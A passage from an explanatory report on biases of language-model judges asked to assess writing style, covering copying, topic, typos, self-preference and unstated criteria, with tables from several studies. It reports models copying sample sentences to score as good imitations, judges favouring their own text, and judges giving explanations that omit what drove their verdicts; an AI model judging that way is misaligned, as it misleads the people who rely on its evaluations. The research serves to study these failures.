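This doesn't show that judges penalise a text for sharing words with a reference, because the human summary was the competing candidate. The overlap score therefore measured how similar the two candidates were. When they were very similar, the judge had little basis for preferring either, so its choice depended more on their position, as it does with other close pairs. When they differed more, the judge's general preference for machine-written text, possibly due to that text being predictable to it, could have a greater effect. Some of the high-overlap summaries also came from a different prompt, which asked a model to rephrase the human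 summary and keep its long phrases, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

To test whether a judge mistakes shared wording for resemblance, a researcher would have to vary how many of the exemplars' phrases a candidate contains. Liu and Chang's judge gave full marks to a near-copy of the exemplar, which is one sign that judges may make this mistake.

### A good imitation that turned out to be copying

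Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, found copying on a large scale. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, gave six models three reviews by each, and asked for a new review in the same style about a kind of product the samples didn't cover. They measured the distance between each new review and the samples with a style embedding rather than a language-model judge. A distance below 0.265 counted as a successful impersonation, because that value best separated pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors.

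Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, and no other model exceeded 1.5%. The researchers then looked for sentences the models had copied from the samples. The human row in the table compares three reviews by each author with three others by the same author. Phrase overlap is each author's highest overlap in three-word sequences, averaged over all authors, where 1 means identical. The ranges cover a simple prompt and a more detailed one.

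| Writer | Sentences identical to one in the samples | Phrase overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 58 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 690–743 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11–17 | 0.23–0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2–3 | 0.15–0.16 |

Gemini repeated whole sentences more than ten times as often as the authors did, although the human comparison covered more text. Sometimes it changed only the subject, as when it replaced "fitbit" with "the developers" in a reviewer's sentence, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". The detailed prompt told the models not to copy. That cut GPT-5.2 Pro's identical sentences from 13 to 1, but Gemini's only from 743 to 690.

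Gemini's reviews also scored as closer in style when they shared more words with the samples, but not significantly closer when they were only similar in meaning. Gupta and Ishihara conclude that copying explains much of Gemini's apparent success. The copied sentences were in the author's style, so the embedding correctly found a resemblance, but copying them doesn't show that Gemini can write new sentences in that style.

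A language-model judge could make the same mistake. Suppose the software answers Sam with "Friday. The report is working again. Nobody has claimed responsibility." Most of this comes from Ruth's email about the printer. It makes less sense than "Friday. It will be ready, if not loved", but it is much more obviously linked to the exemplars. A judge asked which draft Ruth more likely wrote might well choose it. Telling the judge to ignore content may not help, because a phrase copied from Ruth is also in her style.

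### Counting overlap against the exemplars

A program can count copied phrases without a judge. One measure is the share of a candidate's three-word sequences that also occur in the exemplars, leaving out sequences that run across two sentences. The copied reply has five three-word sequences. Three of them ("is working again", "nobody has claimed" and "has claimed responsibility") come from the printer email, so its overlap is 60%. The other draft also has five, none of which occur in Ruth's emails.

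Shared wording should be judged against how much the writer usually repeats. In Gupta and Ishihara's study, human authors repeated some sentences from one review to the next, and most of the models repeated fewer. A draft with no familiar phrases can therefore be less like the author than one with a few. Ruth's four emails share no three-word sequences with each other, so an overlap of 60% is far outside her range, although four short emails are limited evidence of what is normal for her.

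A high count shows that a candidate copied, but not that the copying decided the verdict. To test that, an evaluator can reword the copied phrases in a similar style and rerun the comparison. If the judge now prefers the other draft, the copied wording probably decided the first verdict. To compare two programs, it is enough to report the win rate with and without the drafts that exceed the author's usual overlap.

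### When a shared topic looks like a shared style

A shared topic can mislead a judge even when nobody has copied anything. If three of Ruth's exemplars are about the printer, an email about toner will share words such as "paper", "tray" and "jam" with them, no matter who wrote it.

The basic control uses a foil on the same topic, as in Cho and colleagues' author test. A harder test makes the topic misleading. For example, the exemplars are Ruth's emails about the printer, and the judge has to choose between Ruth's email about the car park and Priya's email about the printer. A judge that passes the basic control and fails the harder test can recognise some of Ruth's style but gives more weight to topic.

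Exemplars on several subjects help too, because the features they share are then more likely to be features of the writer. In Gupta and Ishihara's study, each author's samples covered different kinds of product, and the new review covered another. This prevented a model from succeeding just by staying on topic, but it didn't prevent copying, so a test needs to control for both topic and copying.

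### Typos, slang and missing punctuation

Irregular spelling and punctuation can also change a judge's verdict, even when the meaning stays the same. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four judges 3,822 short model-written answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two workers lacked stamina. The judges decided whether each answer pointed to one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added errors and informal spellings by rule and ran the judges again. The table shows how many verdicts changed at a level of noise the researchers consider realistic.

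| Judge | Punctuation removed | Typos | Informal spelling | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 12.3% |

The kind of informality made little difference. Particles from Singaporean, Indian and West African English changed about as many verdicts as internet slang such as "lol" did. Ryu and colleagues conclude that departures from edited standard English change a judge's verdicts.

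The weaker judges' changes also went mostly in one direction. With typos added, Llama switched from "neither" to naming a person 240 times, and from naming a person to "neither" only twice. If the same happens in judgments of style, a weak judge may pick a winner between two rough drafts when it should call a tie. This is a guess, since the experiment used artificial errors and did not test judgments of style.

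Tidying the text before judging would probably make the verdicts steadier, but it would also remove much of what makes an email Tom's. It is safer to use a judge that handles rough text reliably, and to test it with small changes like Tom's own, such as dropping another apostrophe. Such changes should seldom reverse a verdict. The low rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 suggest that good current judges will mostly pass this test.

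A judge that passes that check might still treat any messy email as Tom's, so it should also be tested on foils with the wrong kind of mess, such as an email by Priya with random typos added. Tom leaves out capitals and apostrophes but spells his words correctly, and a judge that has noticed this should still prefer his real email.

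## Does the judge favour text that reads like its own?

The software that drafts Ruth's replies runs on a language model, and the office may use the same model as its judge. This judge may prefer the software's drafts to a rival program's because they are closer to Ruth's emails, which is what it should reward. Any preference beyond what that resemblance justifies is self-preference.

### Separating bias from quality

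The simplest measure is the own-answer win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge puts its own model's answer above a competitor's. It mixes quality with bias, because a model that writes the best answers ought to win most of its comparisons. Ansari and colleagues, whose eight judges ranked each other's answers to doctors' questions, added a measure that keeps the answer the same and changes the judge:

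self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is best, so a positive result means the model ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. The table compares the two measures for six of the models. The ranks are calculated here from the published win rates and differences.

| Model | Own-answer win rate | Rank from other judges | Rank from itself | Difference |
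|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 almost always put itself first, but the other judges also ranked it near the top. The Qwen models lost most of their comparisons, so win rate alone would not have shown their bias. Removing the written criteria from the prompt made little difference (1.26 places).

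The second measure also has weaknesses. Opus's answers could rise only about one place, so its 0.97 is close to the maximum and is a poor measure of how strong its preference is. The other judges also rank their own answers higher, which pushes the rest down. If all eight judges were equally biased, this would account for about 0.15 of the 1.22 places. The other judges' average is also not the true quality of an answer, since a model may detect a merit in its own answer that they miss.

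A judge can rank its own answers higher than other judges do while giving them lower scores. On a scale of 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a judge marks all answers strictly. An office that compares drafts should therefore check the judge's choices for self-preference, and one that uses a cut-off score should check the scores.

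### Recognition or familiarity

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, traces the two best-known explanations to 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied three models on news summaries and linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

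perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each successive word. A text in which every word had a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Models mostly write words they consider likely, so a model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model.

The explanations predict different mistakes. A judge that recognises its own text should favour it over text by any other model. A judge that favours predictable text should also favour other models' writing that it finds predictable, and should mark down Tom's lower-case emails even when the rival draft comes from a different company's model.

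Żatuchin used data from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five older models chose between a person's description of a product, research paper or film and a description of the same thing written by one of the five. The models each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. But after allowing for the general appeal of each writer's text, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. The margin of error runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true figure could be zero. A five-point preference would almost certainly have shown up.

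A preference shared by all the models fits the predictability explanation better than the recognition explanation. Żatuchin did not measure perplexity, though, so the models may have been responding to something else, such as polish.

### Telling the judge who wrote what

Hiding the models' names does not prevent self-preference. Ansari and colleagues normally gave the judges in the medical study answers without names. When they added the names for 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) reports a similar experiment with plans for defending computer networks. The researchers shuffled the model names on the plans and found that putting a judge's own name on a plan changed the judge's score by an average of zero across four judges.

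Telling a judge outright that a text is its own has a clearer effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then score the selections from 1 to 7. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled "another language model", regardless of their actual source. Most judges both raised scores for the first label and lowered them for the second. For research proposals, the labels shifted the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but "your own" lowered the feasibility score.

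Perhaps a judge doesn't reliably recognise a product name as referring to itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Whatever the reason, a prompt should not identify a draft as the judge's own work, which can happen by accident if the same conversation is used for drafting and reviewing.

Without labels, Chae and colleagues found no self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. This result excludes two judges that barely distinguished between the selections, with at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion falling on just two neighbouring scores. The selections contained no writing by the models, so the judges had no style to respond to. The lack of bias is consistent with self-preference depending mainly on how a text is written. If so, it would be a particular concern when judging style.

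### How much survives a stricter test

Many studies look for harmful self-preference in cases where a judge's own answer is the worse of two, and count how often it still picks that answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that these are often questions the judge finds hard, so it may be guessing. They replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question, kept the better answer as the opponent, and calculated

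excess = probability of picking its own bad answer − probability of picking the other model's bad answer

A judge that is merely guessing should have an excess of about zero.

| Judge | Task | Picks its own bad answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple-choice questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Multiple-choice questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Open-ended requests | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
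| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

On average, 89.6% of the self-preference they measured disappeared. The last row comes from their rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiment, in which GPT-4 was less likely to pick its own weaker summaries than other models' weaker summaries. This removes much of the support for the original result.

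Self-preference varies widely between judges. Some have none, and several of the larger models still favour themselves by 10 to 20 points. The 89.6% reduction obscures this variation because judges with a negative excess count as reductions of more than 100% and offset judges with a large positive excess. Roytburg and colleagues accept that self-preference exists and argue that researchers have often blamed the wrong models for it.

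The closest answer comes from studies of newer judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. It measured how often a judge wrongly passed code on tests the code had failed. GPT-5 did this 20 times as often for its own code as for code by unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B, where 1 means no bias. On simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

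The factor of 20 probably overstates GPT-5's bias, because GPT-5 tends to fail on problems it misunderstood, and it might have passed another model's code with the same mistake. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but this ratio is not adjusted for difficulty.

The medical study has a related problem. A model that is wrong about a drug dose when it answers will probably still be wrong when it judges, so it will rank its own answer too high even if it has no bias towards its own writing. Judging style largely avoids this problem because two drafts of a message to Sam can both give the day as Friday and differ only in style. Any remaining self-preference is more likely to come from the writing.

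Not all judges favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as equal in quality. It counted how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often the judge picked a designated answer in both orders when two other models had written the pair. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat scored 74.1% − 43.4%, or 30.7 points in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19.3% − 42.2%, about 23 points against itself. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them, so one judge's bias is a poor guide to another's.

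### References can raise or lower it

A reference might reduce self-preference by giving the judge a basis for scoring besides its own preferences. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* with 12 multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. Each model wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored all the captions twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without.

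The researchers adjusted for how severe each judge was, then measured how many standard deviations a model's score for its own captions was above the average of all the judges' scores for those captions. Zero means no self-preference, and the highest possible value with 12 judges is about 3.3.

| Model | Without references | With references | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
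| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | 1.19 | −0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.49 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 3.02 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.10 | 1.37 | +0.27 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.05 | 1.52 | +0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 | +0.80 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 1.09 | 2.16 | +1.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 | +1.10 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.86 | 2.62 | +1.76 |

References reduced the bias in four of these models and increased it in six. The increases are somewhat hard to interpret because the bias is measured in standard deviations of the other judges' scores. If references make those judges agree more closely, the standard deviation shrinks, and the same favour towards a model's own captions produces a higher value. One outlier can also distort the figures. LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen's captions exceptionally low scores, and leaving that judge out raises Qwen's value with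 references from 0.49 to 0.93, which removes most of its apparent improvement.

The results still show that a reference doesn't make a judge impartial. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption, which mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. These were reference answers for captions about a sentence long, so the effect sizes may not carry over to exemplars of someone's prose.

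The study also found favouritism between related models. The four models built on Qwen mostly favoured each other. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that had inherited parts of its training. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but that figure includes each model's ranking of its own answers. A judge made by the same company as the drafting software needs checking even if it is a different model.

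### Whose writing is in the exemplars?

Ruth wrote her exemplars herself. Suppose program X runs on a model from judge P's family and program Y on one from judge Q's family. P picks X's drafts 62% of the time, and Q picks them 50% of the time. If *t* is the share a neutral judge would give X, and each judge adds the same amount *g* to its own side, then

*t* + *g* = 62 and *t* − *g* = 50

so *t* is 56% and *g* is 6 points. X is still ahead, but by less than P's verdicts suggest. The calculation assumes that the judges are equally biased and equally good at recognising Ruth's style. A judge from a third family can help to check the result.

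Using other judges helps less when one candidate is a real email by Ruth and the other is an imitation. If models generally favour model-written text, P, Q and the third judge may all favour the imitation. Żatuchin's results make this a serious possibility, although those judges had no exemplars. Exemplars could weaken the preference, because a model's predictions depend on everything in its prompt. After four terse emails, it should assign a terse reply a higher probability. If judges favour predictable text, good exemplars would then make them favour text that resembles Ruth's. None of these studies tested whether exemplars have this effect.

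Even when the same model writes both drafts, a lightly steered draft reads more like the model's ordinary writing than a strongly steered one. A judge from the same model family might therefore prefer the lightly steered draft, even if the other is closer to Ruth.

Exemplars written by a model create a different problem. Suppose the office wants to keep an old chatbot's manner and uses its replies as exemplars. Those replies also have habits common to that whole family of models, such as frequent use of certain phrases. A judge from the family may pick the right candidate because of those habits, and would then seem more accurate than it is. A fairer test has one model from the family write both the matching text and the foil, with only the foil lacking the chatbot's manner. Both candidates then have the family's habits, so those habits can't decide the verdict.

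### A judge that writes its own reference

When no reference answer exists, a judge can write one. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had each of 11 models answer questions, then mark other models' answers right or wrong with its own answer in the prompt as the reference. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, this worked better than ordinary judging when the judge could answer more than half of the questions correctly. The researchers don't expect the 50% threshold to hold for other tasks.

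The method makes the judge's verdicts depend more on whether it can answer the question itself. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly, controlling for whether the candidate's answer was right. With the method, this correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.52 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the multiple-choice questions. This helps when the model can answer correctly, but when it can't, it may reject a correct answer for differing from its own wrong one. Lin and colleagues mention this risk but did not measure how often it occurred.

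In the email case, the judge would read Ruth's emails, write a reply to Sam as it thinks Ruth would, and choose the candidate closer to that reply. If it wrote "Friday. The budget has been warned.", a joking imitation would be closer than a plain answer that Ruth really wrote. The judge would be comparing the candidates with its own impression of Ruth, and drafts by related models would probably resemble that impression most. It is safer to compare the candidates directly with her emails.

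### What reduces self-preference?

Rewording the candidate answers can hide signs of who wrote them. Żatuchin cites a 2025 study by Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Some judges may have had little self-preference to begin with. Roytburg and colleagues reran another rewording study's reading-comprehension test with their stricter control, and two of the three judges showed no self-preference.

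Rewording works for judging content but is useless for judging style, because, like tidying Tom's emails, it removes what the judge has to compare.

A panel of judges from several model families is more suitable than a single judge. If one of five judges gives its own draft an extra point, the average score rises by only 0.2. Koyama and colleagues combined the scores of five of their models, using weights fitted to human ratings. The panel's favouritism towards InternVL's captions was 0.34, compared with 3.03 when InternVL judged its own. For Gemini, which was not on the panel, the figures were 0.18 and 1.84. The panel agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did on one test set and slightly less well on another.

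In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote among judges from five model families also reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. The accuracy of the judges mattered more than the number of families, so adding weak models for variety doesn't help much. A panel also can't correct a preference that all its members share.

Another option is to judge with a family of models that is never used to write candidates. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends this but warns that models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so some of the bias may remain.

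Yang and colleagues changed the prompt instead. Their judge picks the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins on most of these wins overall. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three models' fell by less than a fifth on average. The five criteria would not suit Ruth's emails, which have little depth. An office could replace them with features such as length, greeting and humour, but that would mean writing a rubric again.

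Asking the judge to reason first has given mixed results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. With the stricter control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped some judges but made Qwen models more biased. Scoring each candidate separately may reduce self-preference more, since Pombal and colleagues found it was much stronger in pairwise judging. But separate scores often fail to distinguish similar drafts, so it may be better for an office to keep the pairwise format and use a judge unrelated to either program.

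## What unstated criteria does the judge apply?

A judge with no bias towards position, length or its own writing can still apply a standard that nobody gave it. With exemplars, one danger is that the judge reduces the samples to a short description and grades the candidates against that. Suppose it sums up Ruth's four emails as "informal and witty", then compares two replies to Sam's question about the budget report:

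- "Friday. It will be ready, if not loved."
- "Friday, aka Budget Doomsday! Bring tissues, snacks and a good lawyer, lol."

The Doomsday reply is more informal and has more jokes, so a judge working from the description would pick it. But it is a caricature and much less like Ruth, who makes one quiet joke at a time and uses no exclamation marks.

A judge comparing two responses should base its verdict on the reference examples, but it may instead rely on its own summary of them. Such a summary works like a rubric, but because it is unwritten, nobody can read it or object to it.

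### What would show that this happens?

The worry combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The judge has a summary | It describes Ruth in much the same way from different sets of her emails |
| The summary differs from the target | The description fits Ruth's other emails badly, or fits a colleague's emails just as well |
| The summary drives the verdict | When the description and the emails favour different drafts, the judge follows the description |

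The caricature would win only if the judge relies on an inaccurate summary of Ruth's writing. A judge might call her "witty" when asked, but choose between drafts by comparing their rhythm and sentence length with hers, in which case its poor description would do no harm. Or it might rely entirely on its summary, but have a good one.

Two of the experiments below tested how models learn a rule from labelled examples. This is the closest parallel to giving a judge samples of a person's writing, which none of the experiments did. The other experiments gave judges written criteria or asked them to pick the better text, so they show what judges do with an incomplete standard but not how reference examples change that.

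### Can a model state the rule it follows?

Asking a judge for its criteria would work if models could reliably report the rules they use. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested this in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* with a set of tasks called ArticulateRules. A model saw five-word strings, each labelled true or false by a hidden rule, such as whether the string contained "lizard". It then had to label new strings and, in a separate task, state the rule. On the three kinds of rule that each model classified best, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 72%.

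The researchers also trained GPT-3 until it labelled strings with more than 90% accuracy for ten kinds of rule. The test included altered strings, such as ones with a misspelt word, to catch a model that had learned a slightly different rule. The trained model stated none of 200 rules correctly. After further training on correct explanations, it still stated no rules correctly for seven of the ten kinds. A model can therefore follow a rule reliably without being able to state it.

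These are old models, and the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 suggests that current ones would find such simple rules easy to state. But a person's style is much harder to put into words than "contains 'lizard'", and even a correct statement of a rule wouldn't prove that the model uses it. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model that seems to follow "contains 'lizard'" might follow "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and the difference wouldn't show until the made-up word appeared. Similarly, a judge that describes Ruth's style as short and dry might also reject anything rude, and nobody would know until she wrote a rude email.

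*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared the rules GPT-4 stated with how it classified objects. The model received descriptions of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", with labels showing which ones an invented adjective applied to. After each set of objects, it stated the rule it had inferred and then labelled a new set. Some rules depended only on an object's own features, such as being a blue circle. Others depended on the rest of the set, such as being one of the smallest objects in it.

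| | Rules about the object alone | Rules about the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that fitted the stated rule | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Earlier labels that the stated rule explained | 90.1% | 76.6% |
| Final stated rule equivalent to the true one | 44.1% | 0% |
| Accuracy late in the task, stating a rule | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| Accuracy late in the task, not stating a rule | 98.7% | 73.7% |

The first two figures for rules about the whole set come from a sample of 16 of the 78 rules.

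GPT-4's labels nearly always agreed with its stated rule, but the stated rule was usually wrong. For example, when the true rule was "circle and blue", GPT-4 ended with "large and blue", which fit 85% of the labels it had seen. That rule accepts a large blue triangle and rejects a small blue circle. The caricature of Ruth would be the same kind of mistake, a description that fits most of the samples but picks out the wrong new cases.

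It is less clear whether GPT-4 was already using the rule before it had to state one. It wrote the rule first and the labels afterwards, so it may have followed what it had just written. Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the rule and the labels came from the same internal representation. Their accuracy figures cast some doubt on this, because GPT-4 did about five points worse on both kinds of rule when it had to state one. Stating a rule it was already using should have made little difference. Some of the 96% agreement may therefore be a result of asking GPT-4 to state a rule.

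GPT-4's examples also included objects that the adjective didn't apply to, which could show that a rule was wrong. A judge given only Ruth's emails has no such counterexamples.

### Do explanations name the real cause?

Many judges give a reason with each verdict, and these reasons might reveal an unstated criterion. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reasons include a factor known to have influenced the verdict. Six older judges compared pairs of factual answers and pairs of short stories, with no exemplars. The researchers added a false label to each text, for instance dating one to 2025 and the other to 1950, then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

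The table shows results for the date labels. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose a text when its label went from old to new. The other columns show how many explanations mentioned the date.

| Judge | Factual answers, shift | Factual answers, mentioned | Stories, shift | Stories, mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
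| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Every judge favoured the text labelled as new, and three almost never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen mentioned it often for factual answers but rarely for stories, although they favoured the new label nearly as strongly for stories.

The labels also covered the author's age, education, gender and ethnicity, and whether a person or a model wrote the text. Across all kinds of label, the average shift was about 18 points for factual answers and 23 for stories. Judges mentioned the label in 10% of their explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on hidden shortcuts when the standard is open-ended. The low rate of mention for stories is consistent across judges, but the larger shift isn't, since all five judges in the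 table shifted less on stories. Claude 3 Haiku, the sixth judge, shifted 71 points on stories and never mentioned the date, so a few extreme results may account for much of the higher average.

The set-up may also partly explain the near-zero rates. The prompt asked for a choice and a brief reason why that text was better, and few people would answer that with "because the label said 2025". The rates are also calculated over all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect. If a label changed only 9% of verdicts, an honest judge might mention it in about 9% of its explanations. But the set-up explains little of the gap for the largest effects. Labelling a story's author as educated instead of uneducated shifted Qwen's choices by 74 points, and only 13% of its explanations mentioned education.

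Explanations can also mention a label that had little effect. On factual answers, Qwen referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only three points. Since explanations can leave out real influences too, whether one mentions a label doesn't establish whether that label affected the verdict.

One lesson for Ruth's office is to strip signatures and dates from the candidates. A draft signed "Head of Finance" might benefit from the title even if the judge mentions only tone in its explanation. The labels in this experiment were outside the text, which made their effect easy to measure. An unstated criterion about the writing itself, such as a penalty for jokes at work, would be harder to isolate, and the judge could leave it out of its explanation at least as easily.

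*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examines what happens to a judge's explanation when the label on a summary changes but the verdict doesn't. Five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared two versions of a summary that said the same thing, one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarising program. The researchers then removed the labels, swapped them or replaced them with meaningless badges.

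They report that the explanations changed greatly even where the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81. That figure is hard to believe. They define distance as

(1 − cos(*x*, *y*)) / 2

where *x* and *y* are embeddings of the two explanations. A distance of 0.75 would mean a cosine of −0.5, but explanations of the same pair of summaries should have a positive cosine, even if they disagree. The figure or the formula must be wrong.

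Another of their experiments gives more plausible numbers. When they padded one summary with redundant text, explanations for unchanged verdicts moved by 0.14 to 0.18, and 30% to 55% of explanations used language that suited the padding, such as praise for detail. Some of that praise would probably have appeared without the padding, but the result is still consistent with the idea that a judge can give new reasons for a choice it would have made anyway.

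Judges also changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when they saw false labels and then learned the true ones. The two summaries were equally good and the judges almost never called a tie, so they had little reason to keep their first choice. A judge comparing two drafts from the same software could be in much the same position. When the judges had to quote their evidence before scoring, they changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

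### How judges fill the gaps in a standard

Ruth's emails don't show how much each quality should count, so a judge choosing between "Yes, Friday." and a long, dry reply must decide the weighting itself. The same is true when a rubric lists criteria without ranking them, and *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies how judges weigh the criteria in that case.

The benchmark TradeoffBench uses five pass-or-fail criteria, including completeness and concision. In the main test, judges received a list showing which candidate was better on each criterion, but not the candidates themselves. They also received a strict rule that a candidate wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each candidate was better on something, the judge had to answer that the rule didn't decide. The prompt prohibited weighing the criteria or counting which candidate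 won more of them.

Six open models, with extended reasoning turned off or unavailable, judged every case correctly when one candidate was better overall or the two were equal. On the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. To find out why, the researchers swapped the order of the two candidates. In 577 cases, a judge picked the same candidate in both orders, and it was always the one that won more criteria, so the judges had applied the majority rule that the prompt banned.

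That is a clear example of an unstated criterion, but it explains only part of the behaviour. A judge that breaks the rules may instead be choosing by position. The 577 stable choices are about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported winners that the six judges named in the original order. The worst judge, GLM-4-9B, picked the same position both times on 766 pairs and the same candidate on only 176.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger judge, read the actual texts of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders and never picked an unsupported winner.

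The researchers then gave GPT-6.1-sol the same texts without a rule for settling conflicts. It picked a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations. Of those 176 answers, 119 (29.8% of the 400) left out the premise that the choice required, such as "completeness matters more than concision". The prompt and the output format both changed between the two conditions, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference.

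The condition without a rule is closer to judging by example, although GPT-6.1-sol could decline to choose. Cho and colleagues' authorship prompt required a choice, so a judge using it must decide how much each strength counts whenever two drafts have different strengths. This weighting is a problem only when it is wrong for Ruth and the explanation doesn't reveal it.

A hidden standard can also affect how the judge reads each criterion. On 23 pairs of ordinary chat answers, four human raters agreed that each answer was better than the other in some respect. The strict rule required GPT-6.1-sol to decline to choose between such answers, but it named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Each time, it had applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which showed no conflict. Similarly, two judges could agree that Ruth is "dry" but disagree about which draft is drier.

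People differ in this way too. In another test without a judge, Pan and colleagues applied the strict rule to people's scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of cases when applied to that person's own scores, and in 28.8% when applied to the average of three other people's scores. So a judge with the right list of qualities could still disagree with Ruth's office about a large share of drafts.

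One way to fill the gap openly is to ask the person to settle a few conflicts. The researchers tried this with 80 raters, using up to four earlier choices from each to narrow down the possible weights. Of 4,847 later comparisons, this method decided 110 more than the strict rule alone. Where the rater had a clear preference, 15% of these extra decisions were wrong, compared with 0.7% for the strict rule. We could learn something about Ruth's priorities from a few of her choices, but not enough to predict them reliably.

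### The pull of common taste

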